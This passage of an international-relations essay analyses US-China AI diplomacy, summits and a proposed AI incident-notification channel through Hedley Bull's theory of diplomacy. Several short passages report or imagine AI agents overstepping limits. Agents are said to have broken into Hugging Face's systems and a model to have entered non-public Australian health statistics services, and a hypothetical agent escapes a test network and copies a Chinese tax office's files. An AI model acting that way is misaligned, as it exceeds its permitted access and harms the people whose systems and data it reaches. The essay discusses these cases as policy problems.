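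One later project suggests that the joint tests changed what some institutes did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, which had noticed during the third test that agents struggled with private information even when nobody was trying to trick them. They followed up with twelve routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. This is a modest consequence, but it is explicitly linked to the earlier test, and nobody can show a similar link for most of the summit declarations.

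### The case for learning about China by talking to it

In July 2026, former American officials argued that Washington would benefit from renewed AI talks with Beijing even if they produced no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco that talks helped the United States see where China was going with AI, how it was getting there, and where it was succeeding or failing. She said a government that refused to talk would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

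Chu's argument is close to Bull's, and it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. An American delegation could learn from a disappointing meeting if, for example, Chinese officials spoke readily about hacking but went silent whenever someone mentioned the army, though the Americans might misinterpret the silence.

If former American diplomats say publicly that talks reveal weaknesses for Washington to exploit, Chinese delegates have good reason to reveal none. They can also use the meetings to study the United States. The talks may still benefit both governments, but Washington cannot assume that it will learn more than it reveals.

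Both governments have other reasons to hide things or mislead. A Chinese official who admitted to a serious accident would give Washington an argument for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI. One who explained how a company trained its model might give evidence for the American accusation that Chinese companies copy American models. A state might exaggerate what its systems could do if it feared an attack, or play it down if it feared new export controls. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) quote the consultant George Chen, who thinks the more sensitive subjects will have to wait until the two sides trust each other more. That is a problem for Chu's argument, because the information she wants is among the most sensitive.

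American officials are secretive as well. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for assessing what the most advanced models can do, but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Bessent and his Chinese counterparts could still exchange general advice on testing, much as the network's members did in San Diego. But the US government is unlikely to give China the full framework, since it will not show it to its own citizens.

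### What officials cannot tell each other

Even an honest official may not have the answer, because private companies build the most advanced models and know the most about them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners because the American government had asked for time to assess it. The government had made a similar request to Anthropic about two of its models.

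Diplomats can also depend on companies for news of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, details were still emerging and members of Congress were demanding to know how it had happened. A Chinese diplomat in Washington would have been unlikely to get an explanation from the State Department in the first week.

Lim and Kok regard the absence of private companies from the US–China talks as a gap. Including companies would bring in people who understand the models. But an OpenAI engineer would have both commercial and national reasons to say little in front of officials who regularly deal with OpenAI's Chinese competitors. It might be more practical for each government to question its own companies beforehand and for officials to share only what they had agreed to disclose. Chinese officials may find it easier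 to question their companies, because China's internet regulator already requires companies to submit security assessments before they offer many AI services to the public.

### What the talks are known to have revealed

The public record contains almost nothing that either government learned from the talks and could not have learned elsewhere. The two Geneva readouts list only the subjects discussed and the complaints raised, and the Chinese spokesman quoted in Global Times after the September 2026 session disclosed nothing about its content.

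If American officials learned anything new in Geneva, it was probably about China's priorities, because Beijing chose to raise the issue of chip controls there. Bull expected diplomacy to provide this kind of knowledge. The officials learned nothing from Beijing's choice about what Chinese models could do or how well Chinese companies guarded against accidents.

The officials may have learned much more in private, for example if a delegate hesitated over a question about the army or described a safety test that his government had never made public. American diplomats would put such details in reports that usually stay secret for decades, and China rarely releases its own. The public record therefore cannot show whether the talks gave either government useful intelligence, or whether what the delegates said was true. No one has traced a change in either country's policy to something its officials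 learned in the talks.

Bull would not have expected so few meetings to yield much information. The United States and China also have embassies in each other's capitals, and American diplomats in Beijing presumably report on Chinese AI whether or not the two governments are holding talks about it. Formal talks are most likely to add information about safeguards, since they can bring together specialists whom an embassy may not have.

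It is also uncertain whether better intelligence would make relations between the two countries more orderly. If American officials learned that China was not planning an attack they had feared, they might drop a dangerous plan of their own. If they learned of a good Chinese safety test, they could copy it, and both countries would be safer. But if they found a weakness in the software that runs China's power grid, they might be tempted to keep it secret for use in a war.

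## Reducing friction and the AI incident channel

Information about a rival can prevent a quarrel by showing that the rival meant no harm. Bull treated reducing such friction as a separate function of diplomacy, and he thought it took more than good manners. His ideal diplomatist reasons with people instead of threatening them, speaks of rights rather than demands, and tries to show a foreign government that what he wants would serve its interests too.

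China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made this argument when he met two prominent Americans on 23 October 2026. He told them that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well, and should discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention him raising the controls on AI exports that China had proposed a week earlier.

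### Neumann's objection

Iver Neumann complained in 2003 that Bull "rests content with asserting" that diplomacy reduces friction and never explains how. He suspected that Bull saw this function as merely "derivative of other functions". Writing for E-International Relations, Temperley grants that Bull explained this function less clearly than the others, but replies that Bull was describing the essence of diplomacy, the art of finding common interests. Bull had already assigned that art to negotiation, however, so her reply comes close to conceding Neumann's point.

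Some friction between governments comes from misunderstanding, when one believes that another did something it did not do, or mistakes an accident for a deliberate act. The right information can end such a quarrel if it arrives in time and the recipients believe it. Other friction comes from opposed interests. American officials restrict sales of advanced chips to slow China's progress in AI, and Chinese officials already know this, so a clearer explanation of the policy would not make them object to it less.

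Bull's claim is strongest when a quarrel comes from a misunderstanding, because a diplomat can then remove the cause. When interests are opposed, a diplomat can only keep the quarrel polite and stop it from spreading to other subjects, unless somebody offers a bargain.

Most disputes have both causes. A Chinese official who already resents the chip controls will be quicker to see an American accident as an attack and slower to accept an apology.

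In *The English School on Diplomacy* (2006), Neumann advised studying diplomacy concretely, as something people do within inherited rules and organisations. Two Cold War arrangements show how people succeeded in reducing friction.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963 to reduce misunderstanding. They chose teleprinters over telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, so that translators could work carefully and nobody had to interpret a tone of voice. Each government promised to keep the line working and to deliver any message promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages of prose, so they knew how to use it when war broke out in the Middle East in 1967.

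The original agreement did not specify what was serious enough to justify a message. In 1971 the two governments agreed on rules for nuclear accidents. Each would notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or of signs that someone was interfering with its missile warning system, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Either side could also ask the other for information.

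The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent problem. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews followed each other's warships closely and sometimes aimed guns at them or cut across their path to show nerve. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's crew.

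Both navies wanted to keep watching each other without losing a ship or starting a war by accident. The agreement they signed in Moscow in May 1972 therefore let the surveillance continue but regulated how crews carried it out. Ships following another vessel had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side, or shine searchlights at its ships' bridges. They used agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each government gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. After a collision, the two navies exchanged information through their attachés.

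Naval officers from the two countries also met every year, largely out of public view, to review the previous year's incidents. A captain who behaved recklessly could expect his own superiors to hear about it from the other side. Dangerous encounters became much rarer. The general improvement in relations in the early 1970s may partly explain this, but it can't explain why the navies kept meeting after the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had undone that improvement.

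The agreement did not settle disputes over what each navy had a right to do. The United States held that its warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, and the Soviet government disagreed. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships there deliberately, not because the crews had misunderstood each other. The two governments ended the dispute the following year by agreeing on how to interpret the law.

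The United States and China have a much worse record with such arrangements. The Beijing–Washington hotline already existed in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline went unanswered both times. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice before a call.

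The nearest American–Chinese equivalent of the Incidents at Sea Agreement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes it as a model for AI. They think such meetings can last if they are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But the meetings can also stop easily. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

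### How the governments agreed on the channel

Three days before Washington proposed an AI incident channel, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for accidents with military AI. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), their main fear was that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The group's proposals included a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

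Scott Bessent presented the American proposal for a "notification mechanism" on 20 September, after his talks with He Lifeng in New York. It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, and he said he wanted the two countries to share a view of their "common goals and common threats". ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) noted that China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI, so the mechanism was publicly an American idea at that stage.

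By 26 September both governments had endorsed it in closely matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. Neither text includes Bessent's reference to national security. As written, they could cover anything from an attack on a power station to a chatbot that gives out somebody's address. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

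The two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officials could then have two channels to choose from when an AI system disrupts a military network, and they would need to know in advance which to use.

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described the AI channel more narrowly. Newsroom America reports that he wanted either nation to be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. China has not publicly adopted this wording. A week later, EconoTimes still found no public statement of what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

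| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The two leaders, through operators on duty at all hours | Ships' crews, aircrews and naval attachés | Not announced |
| When to use it | When a leader chose to, with rules for nuclear accidents from 1971 | During close encounters and after collisions | After a "serious" incident, according to Bessent |
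| Duty of the side that receives a message | To deliver it promptly to its leader | To exchange information about the incident | Not announced |
| Routine use | Hourly tests | Annual review by naval officers | Not announced |

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that helps rivals understand each other and so makes accidental escalation less likely. It limits neither country's AI, and nobody can enforce it or verify compliance. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, likewise said at the Brookings Institution on 6 October that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations would require.

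Specialists differ on how much the governments should settle before they start. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War crisis contacts as an example. According to EconoTimes, he argued that Washington and Beijing still lacked shared criteria for when an incident deserved notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

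Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, would start sooner. At the October event, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he recommended "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time. He thought approval from top leaders in Beijing mattered a great deal, even if the first exchanges were modest, because it would allow Chinese officials to engage at all.

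The history of the hotline partly supports Chan, because the line was open for eight years before the two governments agreed on rules for nuclear accidents. But Kennedy and Khrushchev set it up for themselves and their successors, who could decide on the spot whether something was worth a message. An AI channel would probably connect more junior officials. Without a written threshold, they may well wait for permission before admitting to a foreign government that an American or Chinese model has done something alarming. LaRoche's criteria therefore matter more for this channel than for the hotline.

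### If a test goes wrong

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent on a Sunday evening in California, when it is already Monday in Beijing. The agent's task is to break into practice computers on a closed network, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. The agent gets out and enters a server that looks like another practice target but belongs to a Chinese provincial tax office. It copies some files and moves on to a second machine.

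Something similar has already happened between two friendly countries. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

The company in California will probably notice the escape first. Nobody in Washington can warn Beijing until the company tells the government, so the channel depends on a domestic rule about how soon companies must report an escape and to whom. Elmgren and Koh think both countries' systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. They would still start building the channel now, because those systems might take too long to mature.

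An American official then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh would reserve the channel for events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". Stolen tax files would hardly qualify, and neither would the Australian case. Yet Chinese investigators who found an American program on a government server would suspect espionage at once. A better threshold would depend on both the damage and what the other government is likely to believe. The 1971 rules on nuclear accidents came close to this, because they applied to events that could create a risk of war even if nothing had exploded.

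If the official decides to send a warning, somebody in Beijing has to receive it. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI, the American testing institute, could run the American end of the channel, while China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. Each end would then have a diplomat and a technical specialist. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations deteriorate.

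The message should describe when the agent entered, which machines it reached, what it copied and how to shut it out. But to explain how the agent got in, the Americans might have to reveal a flaw in Chinese software that their own intelligence services were using. Export laws could also slow them down, since those laws may restrict sharing technical details about an advanced model. The two governments should agree beforehand that a warning about a failing model does not need an export licence.

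Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message, since American spies who had been caught would also call the intrusion an accident. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington blamed faulty maps, and many people in China never accepted the explanation. A warning is much easier to believe if it arrives before the Chinese have found the intruder, because a spy would have no reason to give himself away, so speed matters even when nobody is in immediate danger. It would also help if the officials at each end already knew one another from the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh recommend.

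The Chinese might find the agent first. Bessent described a channel through which each country would report its own models, but the tax office would want to ask the Americans whether the agent was theirs. The 1971 rules allowed such questions, and the AI channel should too. The side that receives one should have to acknowledge it within a fixed time. Otherwise a call could go unanswered, as in 1999 and 2001.

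Elmgren and Koh would send hostile acts by a government through other channels. That is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hour nobody in Beijing can tell whether the intrusion is hostile, and so which channel to use. Chinese officials would have to treat the event as a possible accident for long enough to ask. They could wait a few hours for an answer if the agent had entered a provincial tax office's network, but if it had entered one that carried nuclear orders, Chinese leaders might have only the few minutes that the experts warned about in September.

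After the intrusion, the two sides would need to review what had happened and change their procedures. Godek and Elmgren include such a review in their proposal, along with shared definitions and routine exchanges of information. The review would serve the same purpose as the annual naval meetings held under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

### Chips, distillation and export controls

The channel can help only with misunderstandings, and the main AI disputes of 2026 were not misunderstandings. The oldest was over American controls on advanced chips, which were China's main complaint at the 2024 Geneva talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax the controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, and notes that such a deal was also rejected in 2024.

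The second dispute was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

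The two governments had already talked about distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. Part of the dispute is factual. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several. Better information might settle that point, but American companies would still want the practice to stop, and their Chinese competitors would still benefit from it.

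This dispute could also discourage Chinese officials from using the incident channel, because a report that a Chinese model had failed in the same unusual way as an American one might look like evidence of copying.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. American officials have long defended their chip controls on security grounds too, so each government can now respond to complaints about its controls by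 pointing to the other's.

The talks do not appear to have eased any of these disputes. American agencies publicly condemned distillation two months after officials discussed it, China drafted new controls after a friendly state visit, and Washington reportedly tightened its chip rules again just before the Shenzhen summit.

But none of these measures ended the talks either. In 2026 the accusation about distillation did not stop He from meeting Bessent, and the new chip rules did not stop Xi from meeting Trump. In July 2024, by contrast, China had suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

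Officials achieved this partly by leaving the chip controls out of the AI talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two writers also wanted open-source policy and Chinese access to American models kept off the agenda. The two governments treated trade similarly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new Board of Trade seems to deal with "non-sensitive goods", which exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. It calls the new boards "a management device" rather than a settlement. In May, neither government's readout of the Beijing summit mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

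Bull would have recognised this as tact, but Beijing may lose interest in talks that never address its main complaint. Elmgren and Koh warn that China has previously demanded concessions in return for taking part in joint mechanisms, and they think the best protection is for both governments to see the channel as useful to themselves. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) similarly attributes the survival of its own unofficial talks with Chinese experts to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

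It is harder to say whether diplomacy kept the official talks alive in 2026. The only possible sign of its effect is that both governments kept meeting when they had reasons to stop, and trade may explain that just as well. Both presidents also wanted tariff cuts and further summits, and either might have ignored the disputes over AI to get them. The two governments have tried to reduce friction by agreeing to set up an AI incident channel. But nobody has publicly reported officials using the channel or the AI talks to calm a real scare, so there is no evidence yet that they have reduced friction over AI.

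## Whether the summits symbolise a society of states

Governments can show that they accept common rules by meeting, even if they settle no quarrels. This is Bull's symbolic function of diplomacy. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he described the diplomatic corps in every capital as "tangible evidence of international society as a factor at work in international relations".

The corps does this through small conventions. Under the Vienna Convention, ambassadors rank by the date on which they took up their posts. At a state ceremony, the ambassador of Fiji may stand ahead of the American ambassador because he arrived a month earlier. This order shows that all these governments accept a rule that treats sovereign states as equals, regardless of their power. Before they had such a rule, disputes over precedence could be deadly. In London in 1661, the French and Spanish ambassadors'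 men fought in the street over whose coach should go first, and several people died.

Ordinary people treat embassies as symbols too. E-International Relations describes the crowds that protested against an anti-Islam film outside American embassies in Cairo and elsewhere in 2012. An amateur had made the film, and the diplomats had nothing to do with it.

### From a permanent corps to a two-day summit

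Bull gave no test for other symbols, but the example of the diplomatic corps suggests one. A symbol of international society has to be public, because people can't interpret a meeting they never hear about. It has to recur, because a single gathering may result mainly from the efforts of one energetic host. Rivals have to take part, because a meeting of allies may show only that those allies get along. The participants also have to acknowledge common rules, because two hostile armies camped on either side of a border for decades meet the first three conditions without symbolising an international society.

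The best sign that states acknowledge a rule is that they defend it when a rival is the victim. In December 1979, a month after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, the Soviet Union voted with the United States in the UN Security Council to demand the hostages' release.

A summit is more visible than the diplomatic corps, but it is a more ambiguous symbol of a society of states. Sharp and Wiseman, in *The Diplomatic Corps as an Institution of International Society*, present the corps as one of the few unambiguous expressions of an international society. An ambassador stays for years and meets his country's enemies at funerals and receptions, whether or not there is anything to negotiate. The host of a summit chooses the guests and the subject, and the delegates go home after two days. Their attendance is also hard to interpret, because the leaders may have come to find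 investors or to be photographed with a more famous leader.

Being public also has a drawback. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who belonged with Bull to a British committee on international theory, disliked the turn to open diplomacy after the First World War. In *The English School, Herbert Butterfield and Diplomacy*, Sharp quotes his complaint that it came from "a facile attempt to pander to the masses". A summit arranged for the cameras is open to the same complaint. But Butterfield was concerned with how governments should conduct policy, whereas a summit can symbolise a society of states only if people see it.

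### China's invitation to Bletchley

In 2023 the British government had to decide whether to invite China to a summit on dangerous AI, even though many guests regarded China as the main danger. Relations with Beijing were poor. In September, newspapers reported that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

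Rishi Sunak invited China, and Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep agreements made at such a summit. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who appeared at the opening with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its controls on selling chips to China. Wu told the delegates that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size. The argument suited a government under export controls, but Wu was also invoking the equality of states, the same rule that places Fiji's ambassador ahead of the American ambassador in the order of precedence.

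Sunak's invitation to China is the best evidence that any host deliberately tried to symbolise a society of states. If he had wanted only to impress British voters, he could have invited only allies and avoided a quarrel with members of his own party. Truss's objection was reasonable for the second day's session on testing models, from which his government excluded China, but weaker for the public session, because a rival does not need to be trustworthy to take part in a symbol of common rules. The diplomatic corps in London has always included ambassadors whom the British government did not trust.

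### Changing themes and guests

The diplomatic corps stands for the same thing every year, but a government that attends an AI summit accepts whatever theme the host has chosen. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit. A minister who went to Bletchley showed some concern about dangerous models, while one who went to Delhi may have wanted only cheaper computing for his country's farmers and hospitals.

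The new themes did bring in more countries. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them poorer, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, which included the Bletchley and Seoul texts. India then held the first summit of the series in the developing world, and far more governments endorsed its declaration than Bletchley's. The summits are a more convincing symbol of a society of states when most states are present, even if the subject has become vaguer.

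The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have sent people of varying rank to the four summits, but never their presidents. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance represented the United States, as Kamala Harris had at Bletchley, and China raised its representation from a vice-minister to a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing. Narendra Modi of India, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada came in person, but the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, stayed away. A year later, the leaders in Delhi included Emmanuel Macron of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, led the American delegation. China was celebrating the lunar new year that week and does not seem to have sent anyone as senior as Zhang.

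Companies are not part of the diplomatic corps, but they were prominent at the summits. Sunak ended the Bletchley meeting by interviewing Elon Musk on a stage in London. In Delhi, Modi lined up the heads of AI companies and had them raise their joined hands for the cameras. These scenes suggest that a few firms have a standing close to that of governments. That may be accurate, and Bull's idea of a wider world political system allows for it, but it makes the summits a less clear symbol of a society of states.

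The series will continue in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland's ambassador to India described a handover from Modi to the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, in ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The motto of the Swiss summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the government expects to spend about six million francs and has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. Sponsors are to have no influence.

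The summits have no permanent secretariat, and no treaty obliges anyone to hold another, yet five governments in a row have taken on the job of hosting. The summits may be becoming an established practice, or each government may simply have wanted to host one.

### The UN dialogue and China's organisation

The UN General Assembly created its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025 and opened it to all member states. It also created the scientific panel whose members the United States later voted against appointing. The first dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, and La Télé reports that it drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, far more countries than had endorsed any summit text.

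Delegates disagreed in public about who should have a voice there. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that doesn't include China. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. This means that companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. He also warned about arbitrary surveillance and wanted AI to be firmly based on human rights. China has long preferred to leave such questions to governments, which is closer to Bull's picture of a society of states than the Swiss position is.

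In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called in Shanghai for a further body, a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to base in that city. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at that autumn's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, after Trump had flown home.

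| | Public | Recurring | Includes rivals | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic corps | Yes | Permanent | Yes, unless governments break off relations | Immunity, precedence, equality of states |
| AI summits | Yes | Five hosts so far, including Switzerland | Yes, at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi | Voluntary principles that change with the host |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | A second session planned for New York in 2027 | Open to all UN members | The UN Charter, with nothing binding on AI |
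| China's organisation | Yes, as proposed | Permanent, as proposed | Depends on who joins | Depends on its founding terms |

A permanent organisation could provide the continuity that the summits lack, and its staff could learn one another's ways as resident diplomats do. But a state that hosts an organisation usually gains influence over it, and the United States is unlikely to join one based in Shanghai.

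States that meet in several forums can still form one society. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States led opposing alliances while their ambassadors attended the same receptions. The forums on AI also share members. India and France, for instance, have hosted AI summits and belong to the UN. As recently as 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

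The United States' vote against the UN panel two years later shows how far that cooperation had declined, but both it and China endorsed the Delhi declaration the same month. They seem to be competing to lead one society rather than setting up two. There would be stronger evidence of two societies if governments had to choose between the powers, for example if the United States refused to sell advanced chips to any country that joined the Chinese organisation.

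### The speeches in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi both spoke about AI at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. APEC has twenty-one members, which it calls economies rather than states so that Taiwan and China can both belong. In *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) describe the formal arrivals, the gala dinner and the group photograph, for which the leaders wore wide red or blue scarves. They also credit APEC with keeping its members talking through wars and trade disputes.

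Xi told the other leaders that they were "like passengers riding the same boat" and urged them to keep trade and technology open. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also told the leaders that the risks needed careful management.

When the two men met separately, China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the ministry described no specific mechanism they had agreed on.

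The two positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Trump rejected worldwide regulation, while Xi used their meeting to ask for coordination between their two governments. Trump can reject worldwide regulation and still accept such coordination, as he had in September when he agreed to the AI dialogue. They differ more over the shared governance rules and technical standards that Xi has also called for, most recently in Shanghai in July. China would have a large part in writing these rules, which might reduce the American lead that Trump wants to protect.

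An international society in Bull's sense does not need rules on every subject. Trump accepted the conventions of the meeting, including the scarf, while rejecting global rules on AI. The scene in Shenzhen is therefore fair evidence that a society of states exists, though it does little to show that this society has accepted rules for AI.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting that day. Castillo and Kurtenbach call it unprecedented, and it overshadowed the rest of the summit. Bull counted the great powers' management of the system among his five institutions, so he would have seen this meeting as a symbol too. It may have suggested to the other leaders in the photograph that three states would make the decisions that mattered.

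### Does diplomacy make a society or reflect one?

What diplomacy does partly determines whether a summit with warm words but few commitments matters. Iver Neumann objected that Bull reduced diplomacy to a reflection of international society. He wrote, in a phrase Kerr quotes, that diplomacy takes on "an epiphenomenal hue" in Bull's work. An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effect of its own.

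Neumann's charge seems hardest to answer for the symbolic function. In her defence of Bull, Temperley concedes that a symbol would seem, by definition, to reflect what it symbolises. But some symbols are also part of what they reflect. When the United States and China opened embassies in each other's capitals in 1979, the embassies showed that the two governments recognised each other and were also part of that recognition.

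James Der Derian, who studied under Bull, built on his brief sketch of diplomatic culture. Bull defined this culture as "the common stock of ideas and values possessed by the official representatives of states". In Der Derian's view, it lets ideas and people cross between societies that are strangers to each other, and so helps to weaken enmities that had looked permanent. He described diplomacy as "the mediation of estrangement". Allies have little estrangement to mediate, so on his account Wu and Raimondo's shared platform at Bletchley mattered more than the session that followed, which was mostly among American allies.

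Adler-Nissen (2015), in *Relationalism or why diplomats find international relations theory strange*, goes further and argues that states do not first exist with fixed interests and then meet. She borrows an example from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who noticed that people speak of the wind blowing as if a wind could exist without blowing. When she worked at the Danish foreign ministry, a colleague told her that officials often left the national position in brackets until the last hours before a meeting, because it was still changing.

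Her most relevant example for the AI summits is a 1905 conference on agriculture in Rome. Henry White, an American delegate, recalled that most of those present expected no result beyond a show of goodwill to the Italian king and nation. But the Italian delegates were tactful and persistent, and the conference led governments to share information on farm products and set up agricultural bureaus across much of the Western world.

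An AI summit could have a similar effect. A small country that accepts an invitation to Delhi has to decide whom to send and what to say, and a ministry that had never considered AI may form a policy in the process. This is plausible, though nobody has measured it. The Rome conference also created offices that kept working after the delegates left, but most of the summits' promises have no such office to carry them out. The safety institutes and Bengio's scientific report are the closest equivalents.

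The view of diplomats as helpful go-betweens can also obscure the role of power. *Just greasing the wheels* calls this view incomplete, and Adler-Nissen warns against separating diplomacy from questions of power. Britain's choice to discuss catastrophe and India's choice to discuss development favoured different countries, but a friendly summit photograph does not show who chose the subject.

Hall suggests that Bull may have thought other institutions, especially the balance of power and international law, did more than diplomacy to sustain international society. If so, even a summit that fully symbolised a society of states would add only a little to order. It could not make up for a collapse in the balance of power or for governments that ignored the law.

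These readings lead to different verdicts on Delhi. If diplomacy only reflects international society, the summit showed that about ninety governments and organisations would accept common wording on AI as long as it required nothing of them, and cancelling the summit would have changed no government's behaviour. If diplomacy helps to make a society, it is too early to call Delhi a failure, because the habit of meeting may later support rules that nobody would accept today. But anyone who takes this view has to say what would count against it, or any empty meeting could be called a beginning. A reasonable test is whether governments at the 2027 Geneva summit take up an earlier promise, such as the thresholds for severe risk that ministers promised in Seoul, or start again with a new theme.

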